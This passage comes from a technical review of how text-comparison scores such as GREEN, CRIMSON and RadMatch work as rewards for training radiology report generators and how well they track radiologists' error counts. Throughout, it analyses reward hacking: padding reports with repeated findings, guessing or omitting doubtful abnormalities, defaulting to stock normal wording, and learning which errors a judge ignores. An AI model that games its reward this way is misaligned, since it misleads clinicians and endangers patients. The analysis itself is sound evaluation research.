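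Weak drafts therefore gain the most from guessing. Ostmeier and colleagues print a sample summary of one model's errors in which the mean GREEN is 0.23, which puts the threshold at only 0.19. The summary's most representative invented finding is a "small right pleural effusion", which a model might write because it is guessing or because it misreads the image.

The derivation assumes that the draft's other findings are fixed and independent of the effusion. Much the same rule holds when the model's m and e are uncertain, with a weighted average of g replacing g. Correlation between findings matters more. Patients with an effusion may have long, difficult reports, where one extra match adds little to the score, while patients without one may have short normal reports, where one false claim lowers it a lot. In that case the threshold can rise above one half.

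The derivation also assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and classes the finding as significant. Insignificant errors don't lower GREEN, so guessing a finding that the judge classes as insignificant can add a match but can't lower the score. This probably applies to few findings, since GPT-4 counted an average of 3.1 significant errors and only 0.15 insignificant ones on 10,000 test pairs.

If the reference is certain to say either "effusion" or "no effusion", the model can also match it by denying the finding. The better choice is then whichever is more probable, so the threshold is one half. The lower thresholds apply to findings that radiologists mention mainly when they are present.

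Finally, p is the probability that the reference contains the finding, which can differ from the probability that the image shows it. In the Stanford sample that Kobayashi and colleagues checked, the original reports omitted 44% of enlarged hearts. If a model gives an enlarged heart a 70% probability, its estimate of p should be only about 39% (0.7 × 0.56). At g = 0.8 this is below the threshold, so the model scores better by omitting the finding, even though the heart is probably enlarged.

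### F1 and plain error counts

Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved a closely related result in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*. They considered a classifier with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 30% of the cases it gives a probability of 30% are positive. To maximize F1 over a dataset, the classifier should mark a label as positive whenever its probability is at least half the best attainable F1. Their proof uses J = TP/(TP + FP + FN), which has the same form as GREEN. The threshold is J/(1 + J), which equals half of F1. The main difference is that J pools counts across a whole dataset, whereas g is calculated for a single report.

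The rule is simpler when the score is a plain count of errors. Stating the finding adds 1 − p expected errors and omitting it adds p, so stating it gives the better expected score whenever p is above one half, regardless of how good the rest of the report is.

| Score attained | GREEN threshold | F1 threshold | Error-count threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.3 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
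| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A threshold below one half is right when missing a finding harms patients more than inventing it. If a miss does three times as much harm, the right threshold is 0.25. GREEN also implies such a ratio, 1/g, so a miss counts 3.3 times as much as an invention at g = 0.3 and 1.25 times as much at g = 0.8. But this ratio depends on how good the rest of the draft is, and it is the same for a collapsed lung as for a healed rib fracture. Lipton and colleagues draw the same contrast between F1 and conventional decision rules, whose thresholds depend only on the costs of the two kinds of error.

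As a result, the best answer for one patient depends on the other patients in the dataset. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a case with a probability of 0.1. If that is the highest probability in the batch, the classifier should mark the case as positive. If there are many other cases and they all have a probability of 0.5, the best F1 is about 2/3 and the threshold is 1/3, so the classifier should mark the same case as negative.

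The method of averaging matters most for rare diseases. In the earlier example of 100 patients, a model found all 40 effusions and missed both pneumothoraces, for a micro F1 of 0.98 and a macro F1 of 0.5. If it also reported a pneumothorax in every patient, it would catch both real cases and add 98 false ones. Micro F1 would fall to 0.46, but macro F1 would rise to 0.52. Lipton and colleagues prove more generally that a classifier with no information about a label maximizes that label's F1 by marking every case as positive, however rare the label is. For a rare label, micro F1 instead favours marking every case as negative.

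They also saw this happen when they set thresholds to maximize macro F1 for 26,853 subject tags on biomedical articles. The system assigned "Platypus" and a few other very rare tags to more than a third of the test documents. A reader would notice a misplaced "Platypus" tag immediately, but an unnecessary "possible fracture" in a radiology report is harder to spot.

In reinforcement learning, each report usually receives its own score, so a disease-based reward computes F1 on one patient at a time. With the five-disease version of CheXbert F1, a normal reference has no positive labels, and a correct normal draft gives 0/0. The software has to assign this a value, and the choice can change how much the model gains from guessing. If the value is 0, inventing a disease in a healthy patient does not lower the reward, but if it is 1, the same error reduces the reward from 1 to 0.

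### Padding

A draft can also raise its GREEN score without taking a position on the doubtful finding. If it states each of its matched findings k times and the judge counts every repetition, the score becomes

km/(km + e),

which approaches 1 as k grows. Candidate A, which missed the effusion but matched three normal findings, scores 3/4. Stating each normal finding twice would give 6/7, or 0.86, and three times would give 9/10. The effusion is still missing.

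Whether repeating findings raises the score depends on the judge. Ostmeier and colleagues gave GPT-4 no rule about repeated findings. A careful judge would presumably merge identical sentences but might count "the heart is normal in size" and "no cardiomegaly" separately. Later experiments test this directly with padded reports. BLEU is less vulnerable to repetition because clipping limits credit for repeated words and the extra words lower precision.

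A draft can be padded without repeating itself. Radiologists often mention the bones, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart, so a draft that describes all of them as normal will genuinely match many references. Each extra match raises GREEN by (1 − g)/(m + e + 1) and makes a missed abnormality lower the score by less, as in the longer version of candidate A. Extra normal matches also raise g, and therefore the guessing threshold, so a padded draft has less to gain from including doubtful abnormalities than a short one.

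### Why the typical report scores best when the image says little

The same reasoning applies to a whole report. A model that maximizes its expected score should write the text c with the highest value of

Σᵣ P(r | image) × score(c, r),

where the sum covers every reference r that a radiologist might have written. If the model can extract nothing from the image, P(r | image) is just the frequency of each report in the training data. The best c is then the same for every patient, and it is the text closest, on average, to everyone's report.

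Suppose 100 patients have reference reports that each describe five regions, and each region where a generated report disagrees with the reference counts as one error. Sixty references are entirely normal. The other 40 contain one abnormality each, with ten patients for each of four diseases, and each disease affects a different region. A template that calls every region normal gets a GREEN score of 1 on the normal patients and 0.8 on the others, for an average of 0.92. A report that always states the same one of the four diseases averages 0.76. The normal template scores much higher even though it detects none of the 40 abnormalities.

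The plausible default comes from the patient population rather than the individual patient, so it isn't always a normal report. In the Stanford collection, the automatic labeller marked an effusion as present for 39% of images. If a model had only this rate to go on, stating an effusion in every report would score better than leaving it out as long as GREEN was below 0.64, the value at which g/(1 + g) equals 0.39. On a ward full of very sick patients, the default could be an effusion and a slightly enlarged heart.

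Reinforcement learning can make this worse than SFT does. A model that reproduces the frequencies in its training data might state an effusion in 39% of its drafts for an uninformative image. Maximizing the expected reward instead favours stating it always or never, because one choice usually has the higher average. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, derive this push for a version of GRPO that subtracts the group's average reward without dividing by the spread. If a model gives one of two answers with probability h, the expected push toward that answer is proportional to

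h(1 − h) × (its average reward − the other answer's average reward).

The push continues until the drafts nearly all agree.

Their experiments concern logic problems, program checking and school mathematics, but the incentives are similar to those in radiology reporting. A safe answer always earns a payoff b because it isn't checked. A risky answer earns r only if a checker accepts the supporting evidence, which happens with probability p. The simple prediction is that the model keeps trying the risky answer when pr/b > 1, and it had not abandoned that answer by the end of any run where the ratio was above 1. In a radiology report, a standard sentence reporting normal findings resembles the safe answer, and a specific abnormality resembles the risky one.

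Bottman and Oblomkov also found that training on cases where the safe answer is correct strengthens that answer everywhere, including where it is wrong, because all cases share the same model. If this carries over to chest X-rays, training on the many patients without an effusion will make a model more likely to write "no effusion" when the image is ambiguous. Rewarding the risky answer too heavily had the opposite effect. At pr/b = 3, two models that judged whether programs contained bugs recognized only 45% and 52% of the correct programs. Heavily rewarding reports of abnormalities could similarly lead a model to report disease in healthy patients.

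### How GRPO amplifies differences in wording

Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards. For draft i with reward Rᵢ, this gives the advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages the draft:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) uses this formula to train a chest X-ray model, with BLEU-4 as the reward and four drafts per image.

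Four drafts that state exactly the same findings in slightly different words might score 0.10, 0.11, 0.12 and 0.13 on BLEU-4. Their mean is 0.115 and their standard deviation is 0.0112, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Rewards of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00 would give the same advantages. The update is therefore as strong as if one draft had been far more accurate than another, even though the drafts differ only in wording. Some software divides by n − 1 when computing the standard deviation, as *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) does, which changes the advantages to about ±1.16 and ±0.39.

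*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that, with two drafts per image, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the score difference and preserves only which draft scored higher.

If the four rewards were exactly equal, the group would provide no useful signal. Such ties are common with a score that compares only diseases, but rare with one based on wording. *CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sampled four reports for each of 80,000 images and used the highest- and lowest-scoring reports as a preference pair for DPO. All four reports had the same GREEN score for 1.6% of the images, but the same BERTScore for only 0.04%. Ordinary DPO records which report scored higher but not by how much, so a pair that differs only in phrasing can influence training as much as one in which a report misses a disease.

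Random differences in wording should largely cancel out over thousands of images, but consistent ones won't. If "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax" is the most common phrasing in the references, drafts that use it will tend to score above their group's average, and the model will learn to use it more often. This is harmless when the phrase is true, but it becomes a problem if the model uses the phrase out of habit in doubtful cases.

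Researchers can omit the division. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that omitting it improved both quality and variety on general writing tasks with noisy, continuous rewards, but made little difference when rewards were sparse and noise-free. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also omits it. Without the division, the four similar drafts have advantages between −0.015 and 0.015, and groups with large differences in reward have more influence. But the direction of the update stays the same, so training still favours typical wording.

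### What a KL penalty limits

Most methods also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If π is the model in training and π₀ is a fixed reference model, usually a copy of the starting model, the divergence for one image is

KL = Σ_y π(y) log[π(y)/π₀(y)],

where the sum covers all possible reports y. Training subtracts β times this value from the objective. A larger β keeps the model closer to π₀.

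The penalty is effective against nonsense. If the starting model gives a string of words a probability of one in a million, a trained model that always writes that string incurs a penalty of ln(1,000,000), or about 13.8. When Guo and colleagues removed the penalty, the average reward dropped toward zero early in training.

The divergence penalty does much less to prevent plausible mistakes. Suppose the starting model states an effusion in 30% of its drafts for an image. A new model that never states it, but keeps the relative probabilities of the other drafts, has a divergence of −ln 0.7, or 0.36. A model that always states it has a divergence of −ln 0.3, or 1.20. The penalty is lower for leaving out the effusion because the starting model already did so more often. It depends only on how far the new model moves from the starting model, so it would be the same whether or not the patient had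 an effusion.

Dividing by the group's spread also weakens the penalty, because training weighs the penalty against the difference in advantages. In the BLEU-4 example, two drafts whose rewards differ by only 0.01 have advantages that differ by about 0.9.

The choice of reference model matters too. Guo and colleagues warn against updating it as a running average of the model in training, because the reference model can then pick up reward hacking and stop correcting it. They instead reset it every few rounds to the version with the best validation score. But that score combines several word-overlap measures with a small contribution from RadGraph F1, and none of these measures uses the image. A version that scored better by writing more typical reports could still become the new reference model.

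### What the reference still tells the model about the image

The strongest reply to this is that the radiologist who wrote the reference report did look at the image. Hein and colleagues argue that reference reports make text-only scoring "factually grounded", so it doesn't need a judge that can read X-rays. If an effusion is visible and the radiologist reported it, drafts that mention it will tend to score higher than otherwise similar drafts that don't. Over many patients, the model can learn which image features predict that difference.

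Guo and colleagues sampled four drafts for each of 2,130 validation examples and computed advantages separately from BLEU-4 and disease-label F1. The two advantages had the same sign for 75.6% of drafts before reinforcement learning and 80.5% afterwards. BLEU-4 therefore often pushes the model in the same direction as a disease score would, although the two conflicted for about a quarter of drafts initially. Both scores also use the same reference report, so their agreement doesn't show that either one reflects what the image shows.

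Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments suggest that the reply should hold when training rewards real improvement. They compared a checker that rewarded correct answers with a lottery that gave rewards at random but had the same average reward at the start. On one set of logic problems, with pr/b at 0.95, all four models trained with the checker initially gave fewer honest answers but recovered to between 68% and 85%. Every model trained with the lottery collapsed. Training with the checker could make the models accurate enough for the risky answer to be worthwhile.

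A reference report can do the same for an abnormality that the model can learn to detect. The model's estimate of p will move toward 0 or 1, where every threshold in the table gives nearly the same answer. But if an effusion is too faint for the image encoder to register, a draft that reports the effusion will be right only as often as such effusions occur among similar-looking patients. The radiologist's report then works much like the lottery, and the safest or most common wording scores best.

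## How closely the scores follow radiologists' error counts

The usual evidence for a report score is that it agrees with radiologists' error counts. Radiologists compare each candidate report with its reference and count the errors. Researchers then check whether the candidates with the most errors also have the worst scores.

Kendall's tau measures this by taking every possible pair of candidates. A pair is concordant if the score and the radiologists' counts put its two reports in the same order, and discordant if they put them in opposite orders. Then

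τ = (concordant pairs − discordant pairs) / all pairs.

When there are no ties, a tau of 0.6 means the two orders agree on 80% of pairs, and a tau of 0 means they agree on half, as expected by chance. Most of the values below are τ_b, which corrects for ties. A higher value always means better agreement.

### Four sets of annotated reports

ReXVal, the oldest of the four, has 50 reference reports from MIMIC-CXR, each with four candidates. The candidates are radiologists' reports on other patients, which ReXVal's creators retrieved from the MIMIC-CXR training set. According to *CRIMSON* (Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues, 2026), the creators chose each candidate to do as well as possible on one score: CheXbert, BERTScore, RadGraph or BLEU. Six radiologists then counted the errors in each candidate and marked the clinically significant ones. The average candidate has 1.6 errors, of which 1.2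 are significant.

For RadEvalExpert, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RadEval*, took 208 references (148 findings sections and 60 impressions) from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert Plus and ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 79 American sites. Each reference has three model-written candidate reports (624 in total), from the chest X-ray models CheXagent and MAIRA-2 and a baseline model released with CheXpert Plus. Board-certified radiologists counted errors in ReXVal's categories and in a new one for poor grammar. These candidates are much worse than ReXVal's, averaging 4.7 errors, 3.9 of them significant.

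Baharoon and colleagues built RadPref from 100 reference reports in ReXGradient-160K, each with two candidate reports. Three cardiothoracic radiologists rated every candidate from 1 (completely wrong or clinically dangerous) to 5 (equivalent to the reference) and listed its errors. Baharoon and colleagues say the candidates include model-written, randomly chosen and deliberately edited reports. According to *RadMatch*, however, every pair in the released data consists of one report by MedGemma, a medical model from Google, and one by a GPT model. If so, the raters were also comparing two writing styles.

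MetricEval-BodyCT is the only one of the four that covers CT. Raidium, the Paris company that developed RadMatch, took 100 American reports, half on the chest and half on the abdomen and pelvis. A language model rewrote each report three times in a single style and planted between zero and seven errors in each copy, 1,072 in all. Length and style don't vary with the number of errors, so neither reveals how many a copy contains. Two of four radiologists independently read each of the 300 copies without knowing what had been planted, and together they logged 1,582 errors. They logged only three errors in 32 readings of the 16 copies with no planted errors.

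### How the newer judges work

The results include three judges newer than GREEN. The earlier example helps to compare them. Its reference report describes a small left effusion and three normal findings. Candidate A states that there is no effusion, B is correct but brief, and C puts the effusion on the right.

RadFact splits both reports into phrases that each state one finding. A language model then decides whether the reference supports each of the candidate's phrases, and whether the candidate supports each of the reference's. Precision is the share of the candidate's phrases that are supported, recall is the share of the reference's phrases that are supported, and F1 is the usual summary of the two. Candidates A and C each have one unsupported phrase out of four in both directions, so both score 0.75. Candidate B has full precision, but its recall lies between 0.25 and 1, depending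 on whether the model accepts "otherwise normal" as support for the three normal statements. Its F1 is between 0.4 and 1, much like its GREEN score. RadFact doesn't record the type or severity of the errors it finds.

CRIMSON ignores normal findings. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 extracts the abnormal findings from both reports and gives each a weight: 1 if it is urgent, 0.5 if it isn't urgent but would change the patient's care, 0.25 if it is worth recording but needs no action, and 0 if it is expected or harmless. The patient's age and the reason for the scan can change the weight. For example, a calcified aorta gets 0 in a 75-year-old but may get 0.5 in a 25-year-old.

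The judge next pairs the findings that occur in both reports and checks eight attributes, such as location, severity and size. Each clinically significant attribute error adds 0.5 to a penalty e. A matched finding of weight w then earns w × w/(w + e). If C is the total credit, F the total weight of the candidate's false findings and W the total weight of the reference's abnormal findings, the score is

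S = (C − F) / W.

When the reference contains no findings that carry weight, a candidate without false findings scores 1. Negative values are compressed so that they never fall below −1.

If the judge gives the small effusion a weight of 0.5, candidate A scores 0, B scores 1 and C scores 0.5. This is the first score that clearly ranks B alone at the top. A report that calls everything normal scores 0 whenever the patient has a significant abnormality, no matter how many of its normal statements are correct.

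CRIMSON also changes the guessing threshold. Suppose the reference's other findings have a total weight W, and one more finding, with weight w, is uncertain. While the score stays positive, a true claim adds w/(W + w) and a false one subtracts w/W. Stating the finding therefore raises the expected score only if its probability exceeds (W + w)/(2W + w), which is always above one half. With W = 1 and w = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6. Below zero the scale flattens, so each further invented finding lowers the score by less.

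RadMatch first uses a language model to turn each report into a list of findings, including normal ones, and rate each one as critical, urgent, notable or routine. A normal finding can be critical if it answers the doctor's question, as "no pulmonary embolism" does when the doctor suspects an embolism. The model then groups findings from the two reports that concern the same structure and abnormality, even if the reports contradict each other. Finally, RadMatch uses fixed rules and the model to compare ten attributes within each group and decide which differences would change the patient's care.

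The result is a count of errors rather than a ratio. Leaving out a routine normal statement isn't an error, so candidate B has no errors. A and C have one significant error each, assuming the effusion is notable. As with any plain error count, the guessing threshold is one half, and padding a report barely changes the result.

Radiologists checked 1,091 of RadMatch's decisions on 60 studies. They confirmed 98.5% of its matches and 93.6% of the errors it counted, but agreed with only 75 of its 100 decisions to call an error significant. They could see RadMatch's answers, so they probably agreed more often than they would have after an independent reading.

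A fourth judge, FineRadScore, checks a report line by line. According to Xu and colleagues, it combines the number of incorrect lines with their clinical severity, so the score roughly reflects both the risk to the patient and the work of correcting the draft. They didn't test it because it depends on a commercial model.

### The results

The table shows the correlations that *RadMatch* gives for all four benchmarks. Some come from earlier papers and others from new runs. SRR-BERT is a disease labeller like CheXbert, but with 55 labels instead of 14.

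| Score | ReXVal (all errors) | RadEvalExpert (significant errors) | RadPref (significant errors) | MetricEval-BodyCT (significant errors) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists with one another | 0.81 | not given | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| RadMatch | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| CRIMSON | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| GREEN | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| RadCliQ | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| RadFact | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
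| RadGraph F1 | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| BERTScore | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.04 |
| SRR-BERT | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| BLEU | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.30 | 0.01 |

On ReXVal, GREEN reaches 0.63, CRIMSON 0.65 and RadMatch 0.79, while the radiologists agree with one another at 0.81. The gap between GREEN and CRIMSON is well within the sampling error of about ±0.07. BLEU comes last, which fits the original ReXVal study. *Faithful AI in Medicine*, a review, reports that the study found BLEU and the disease-label F1 matched radiologists' judgments poorly, while BERTScore and RadGraph F1 were more reliable. Another review, *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for radiology report generation*, adds that RadCliQ came closest to the radiologists. The ReXVal team also created RadCliQ and fitted its weights to radiologists' error counts, so its value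 on ReXVal is probably too favourable.

Most of these correlations shrink on RadEvalExpert. RadGraph F1's falls from 0.57 to 0.01 and GREEN's from 0.63 to 0.18. This may be because retrieved reports are easier to rank. A retrieved report can be nearly identical to a common normal reference, or it can describe a different disease, and almost any score will separate those two cases. Model-written reports tend to resemble one another and to contain several errors each. Researchers want to rank model-written reports, so RadEvalExpert is probably the better guide to how the scores work in practice, although it mixes several hospitals and two report sections.

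Length is another reason to discount the ReXVal results. A candidate report's word count has a correlation of 0.59 with the radiologists' error counts there, presumably because a longer report about another patient contains more false statements. That is higher than the correlations for RadGraph F1, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and BLEU, and only slightly below GREEN's. On MetricEval-BodyCT, where length was held steady, word count has a correlation of 0.02 with all errors, and every score in the lower half of the table except SRR-BERT has a correlation of 0.10 or less with significant errors. CT reports differ from X-ray reports in other ways, so length may explain only part of the drop in correlation.

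### Counting errors or taking a ratio

Some of the differences between judges come from how they calculate their scores. Suppose one draft has one matched finding and one error, and another has nine matched findings and three errors. GREEN scores the second higher, at 0.75 against 0.50, but a radiologist who counts errors will rate it worse. Both rankings are reasonable, but the benchmarks reward only the one that agrees with the error count.

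Baharoon and colleagues tested this on ReXVal by replacing GREEN's ratio with its raw error count. Across the four groups of candidates, the correlation with significant errors was 0.62–0.70 for the ratio and 0.71–0.80 for the raw count, although both came from the same judge. CRIMSON's correlations also rose, from 0.61–0.71 to 0.77–0.80, when they replaced its score with a weighted count of errors.

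Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Jev Judge Radiology Reports?*, found a larger effect. They built an evaluator on Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each of several fixed answers. The evaluator splits both reports into findings, uses Jev to estimate whether the other report supports, contradicts or doesn't address each one, and adds up the probabilities of disagreement. On 200 RadEvalExpert candidates, a version that used several questions per finding had a correlation of 0.32 with the total number of errors radiologists counted. Calculating an F1 score from the same answers instead reduced the correlation to 0.11. On another dataset, RadEvalX, the two correlations were close, at 0.58 and 0.56.

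They also tried a baseline that counts the findings in both reports without checking whether any are correct. Its correlation with total errors on the full RadEvalExpert set was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for GREEN. For significant errors, the correlations were nearly equal, at 0.21 for the baseline and 0.19 for GREEN. A report with more findings offers more opportunities for error, and a ratio like GREEN discards most of the information about how many findings there are.

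RadMatch's advantage can't all come from its three stages. Its developers also gave the same language model both reports in one request and asked only for the number of significant errors. This single request reached 0.81 on ReXVal and 0.56 on RadEvalExpert, slightly above the full system's 0.79 and 0.52. A capable model that returns a count therefore seems to be enough for agreement with radiologists. The stages add a record that a person can check and a count that separates significant errors from trivial ones more clearly.

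This doesn't make GREEN a sound reward, because developers who train on it normally use its ratio. The ratio's correlation is therefore the relevant one, and the ratio also creates the low guessing thresholds.

### Comparing patients or comparing drafts

Xu and colleagues analysed RadEvalExpert in two ways, and the results seem to conflict. When they pooled all 624 candidates, BLEU, ROUGE, BERTScore and RadGraph had no significant correlation with the number of significant errors. CheXbert had a small but significant correlation in the wrong direction (−0.07), with higher scores going with more errors. But in an analysis meant to compare candidates within each study, BERTScore's correlation was 0.16 and BLEU's was 0.15, both significant and not far below GREEN's 0.20.

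Both results can hold because the pooled analysis mostly compares candidates for different patients. Of its 194,376 pairs of candidates, only 624 (0.3%) describe the same study. Suppose one patient's reference is a short impression, and three candidates with 0, 1 and 2 errors have BLEU scores of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Another patient's reference is a long findings section full of stock sentences, and candidates with 4, 5 and 6 errors score 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. BLEU ranks each patient's candidates correctly, so τ is 1 within both studies. But it ranks all nine pairs that mix the two patients in the wrong order, so the pooled τ is (6 − 9)/15, or −0.2.

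CheXbert's result may have a similar explanation. If the software gives correct normal drafts an F1 of 0, drafts for the easiest patients get the lowest scores. A draft for a sicker patient can identify two diseases correctly and get a good F1, yet still contain five errors of location or severity.

The second analysis also drops any study where the score being tested doesn't distinguish between the candidates. It keeps 188 of the 208 studies for BERTScore but only 89 for BLEU, which often gives short texts a score of zero. According to *RadMatch*, the benchmark's scripts then pool the remaining reports instead of comparing only those from the same study. A rerun with these scripts gave 0.12 for BLEU and 0.06 for BERTScore, so the evidence that either score works within studies is fragile.

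GRPO compares drafts written for the same image. A score that only separates difficult patients from easy ones would correlate well with error counts when all patients are pooled, but it would be useless for choosing between those drafts. Even the best judges look weaker on this stricter test. RadMatch's lead over CRIMSON on significant errors shrank from 0.27 to 0.10 when its developers compared only candidates from the same study.

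Huang and colleagues also compared pairs of candidate reports for the same examination, using the first formula above and counting ties as zero. Their Jev evaluator scored 0.205 and the simple count of findings scored 0.101. On a smaller sample with 69 such pairs, Jev scored 0.246 and RadMatch 0.043. The difference is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 0.41, and RadMatch is at a disadvantage because whole-number counts often tie. None of these values is high enough to suggest that a score can reliably pick the better of two drafts.

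### Missed and invented findings

A score's agreement with the total error count doesn't show which kinds of error it tracks, so Xu and colleagues repeated their study-by-study analysis for each category of significant error. SRR-BERT and CheXbert tracked omissions fairly well, at 0.51 and 0.50, while GREEN reached 0.25. For false findings, GREEN did best of the scores they tested, but its result of 0.08 was not significantly different from zero.

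A score that drops for missing findings but hardly changes for invented ones is a worrying reward, because it gives training more reason to add doubtful abnormalities than to remove them. GREEN's formula pushes a weak draft in the same direction. CheXbert's result is compatible with its pooled correlation, even though that correlation was in the wrong direction, because a report that misses a disease loses a true positive regardless of how scores compare across patients.

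The newer judges are better at detecting invented findings. On the same category in RadEvalExpert, RadMatch reached 0.41 and CRIMSON 0.36. On MetricEval-BodyCT, the correlations with the number of invented findings were 0.63 for RadMatch, 0.44 for CRIMSON, 0.22 for RadFact and 0.16 for GREEN, compared with 0.82 between radiologists. Omissions on MetricEval-BodyCT were much harder to detect, and no judge exceeded 0.18, although the radiologists agreed at 0.66. Only 33 of the 100 CT studies had candidate reports that differed in the number of omissions, so that comparison rests on few cases.

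Detecting an error in a single sentence is easier than scoring a whole report. Huang and colleagues tested the model Jev on nearly 20,000 chest X-ray sentences, some with a planted error. Its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random faulty sentence a worse score than a random correct one, was 0.977 for sentences that wrongly denied a finding and 0.984 for sentences with a wrong location. On whole reports from RadEvalExpert, the correlation between its scores and the number of significant errors was only 0.35. Much of the difficulty seems to be in deciding how many errors a report contains and which of them matter.

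### How far radiologists agree

Radiologists also find it difficult to separate significant errors from insignificant ones. On MetricEval-BodyCT, agreement between two radiologists reading the same candidate report was 0.69 for the total number of errors but only 0.40 for the number of significant ones. All the planted errors were meant to be significant, yet the radiologists judged only 29% of the errors they logged to be significant. They considered 71% of the invented findings insignificant, often because the added finding was harmless. The gap is smaller on RadPref, where agreement was 0.89 for all errors and 0.77 for significant ones.

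RadMatch's 0.45 on significant CT errors is slightly above the radiologists' 0.40, but this doesn't mean it is better than a radiologist. Suppose each radiologist's count equals a shared judgement plus independent noise. If each radiologist's counts have an ordinary correlation of ρ with the shared judgement, two radiologists' counts correlate at ρ². An agreement of 0.40 then gives a ρ of about 0.63, so a metric that matched the shared judgement perfectly would score about 0.63 against one radiologist. The calculation is only approximate for Kendall's tau, but it shows that a metric can score above the agreement between radiologists.

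Specialists' low agreement on which errors are significant also affects GREEN, whose formula counts only the errors that its judge labels significant. A reward built this way relies on a single judge's labels even where specialists disagree. A model in training could gain reward by learning which errors the judge tends to label insignificant.

### Who tests whose score

Most of these comparisons come from researchers who also developed one of the scores being compared. The team behind ReXVal introduced RadCliQ. RadEval's first and last authors, Justin Xu and Jean-Benoit Delbrouck, also co-authored GREEN, which came first in RadEval's pooled analysis. Baharoon and colleagues developed both RadPref and CRIMSON, and Raidium developed both MetricEval-BodyCT and RadMatch. In each case, the researchers' own score had the best headline result.

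Baharoon and colleagues also created RadJudge, a set of 30 difficult comparisons on which three radiologists had agreed. CRIMSON matched the radiologists on all 30 and GREEN on 10. The categories include ignoring normal findings and taking the patient's age into account, the principles on which the team designed CRIMSON. None of this implies misconduct, because a team with a clear idea of what matters in a report will probably build it into both its score and its benchmark.

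RadMatch's results on other teams' benchmarks are more informative. It leads on ReXVal and RadEvalExpert. On RadPref, it leads on error counts but only ties with CRIMSON, at 0.64, on the test RadPref was designed for, which compares the difference between two candid
reports' scores with the difference between their ratings.

The best outside check comes from Huang and colleagues at Macao Polytechnic University, who included their own evaluator in the comparison. They used RadEvalX, which pairs each of 100 reference reports from IU X-ray with one model-written report, and for which two radiologists agreed on the error counts. RadMatch and Jev were nearly equal on total errors, at 0.58 and 0.57, but RadMatch was ahead on significant errors, at 0.49 against 0.35. On 200 RadEvalExpert candidates, RadMatch reached 0.49 on significant errors, close to the 0.52 that its developers report for the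 full set.

Huang and colleagues also found that RadMatch's consistency depends on its settings. Of the 50 reports they tested, only 10% got the same score in all five runs with random sampling on, compared with 82% with it off. The choice of software can matter just as much. Baharoon and colleagues calculated RadCliQ with RadEval's code and found correlations of only 0.12 to 0.35 on ReXVal's four groups, compared with 0.61 in the table. They used smaller groups and counted only significant errors, but the correlations for the other scores fell much less.

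### What correlation can't show

All four benchmarks ask radiologists to compare a candidate report with its reference, so gaps in the reference distort the radiologists' error counts as well as the metric scores. Even a perfect correlation between the counts and the scores would show only that a program can replace a radiologist in comparing two texts. It would not show that either text matches the image.

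The benchmarks also use reports that nobody had trained to score well. ReXVal comes closest to an exception, because each candidate was picked for its high value on one score. This didn't noticeably weaken the scores' correlation with radiologists' error counts. In the analysis by Baharoon and colleagues, BLEU and CheXbert had their highest correlations, 0.52 and 0.46, on the candidates selected for them. But all the candidates came from reports that radiologists had written for real patients, which wouldn't repeat one normal sentence five times or list diseases just in case, as a model in training could.

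A metric that correlates with radiologists' error counts can still be a poor training reward. On ReXVal, word count correlates with those error counts almost as well as GREEN does, and shorter reports tend to have fewer errors. But a model rewarded only for brevity would learn to produce an empty report, which contains no invented findings but misses every abnormality.

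## Tests with constant, padded and altered reports

Comparing a score with radiologists' error counts shows how well it ranks ordinary reports. Researchers can also write a report with a known fault and see how it scores. This test doesn't need a radiologist, because the researchers already know what the fault is.

### The same report for every patient

In 2020, Pino and colleagues compared published report generators with baselines that made little or no use of the image. The simplest gave every patient the stock normal report described earlier, which they assembled from some of the most common normal sentences in IU X-ray. Others copied the report of a random training patient or of the patient with the most similar image, or listed the 50 most common words in random order. They also trained two small neural networks.

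| Source of the report | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | Label accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant normal report | 0.455 | 0.165 | 0.357 | 0.915 | 0.500 |
| Random training patient | 0.362 | 0.075 | 0.264 | 0.894 | 0.508 |
| Patient with the most similar image | 0.383 | 0.100 | 0.288 | 0.903 | 0.518 |
| 50 common words, shuffled | 0.375 | 0.000 | 0.224 | 0.835 | 0.509 |
| Their better-labelled neural network | 0.361 | 0.106 | 0.314 | 0.918 | 0.508 |
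| Four published systems (range) | 0.330–0.482 | 0.081–0.189 | 0.311–0.380 | 0.902–0.916 (two systems) | not given |

The constant report scored higher than two of the four published systems on BLEU-1 and ROUGE-L, and higher than three of them on BLEU-4. Even the shuffled words had a higher BLEU-1 than the neural network in the table. The published systems' scores came from their own papers, which may have split the data or cleaned the text differently, so small differences mean little, but a report that ignores the image should not score in the same range as these systems.

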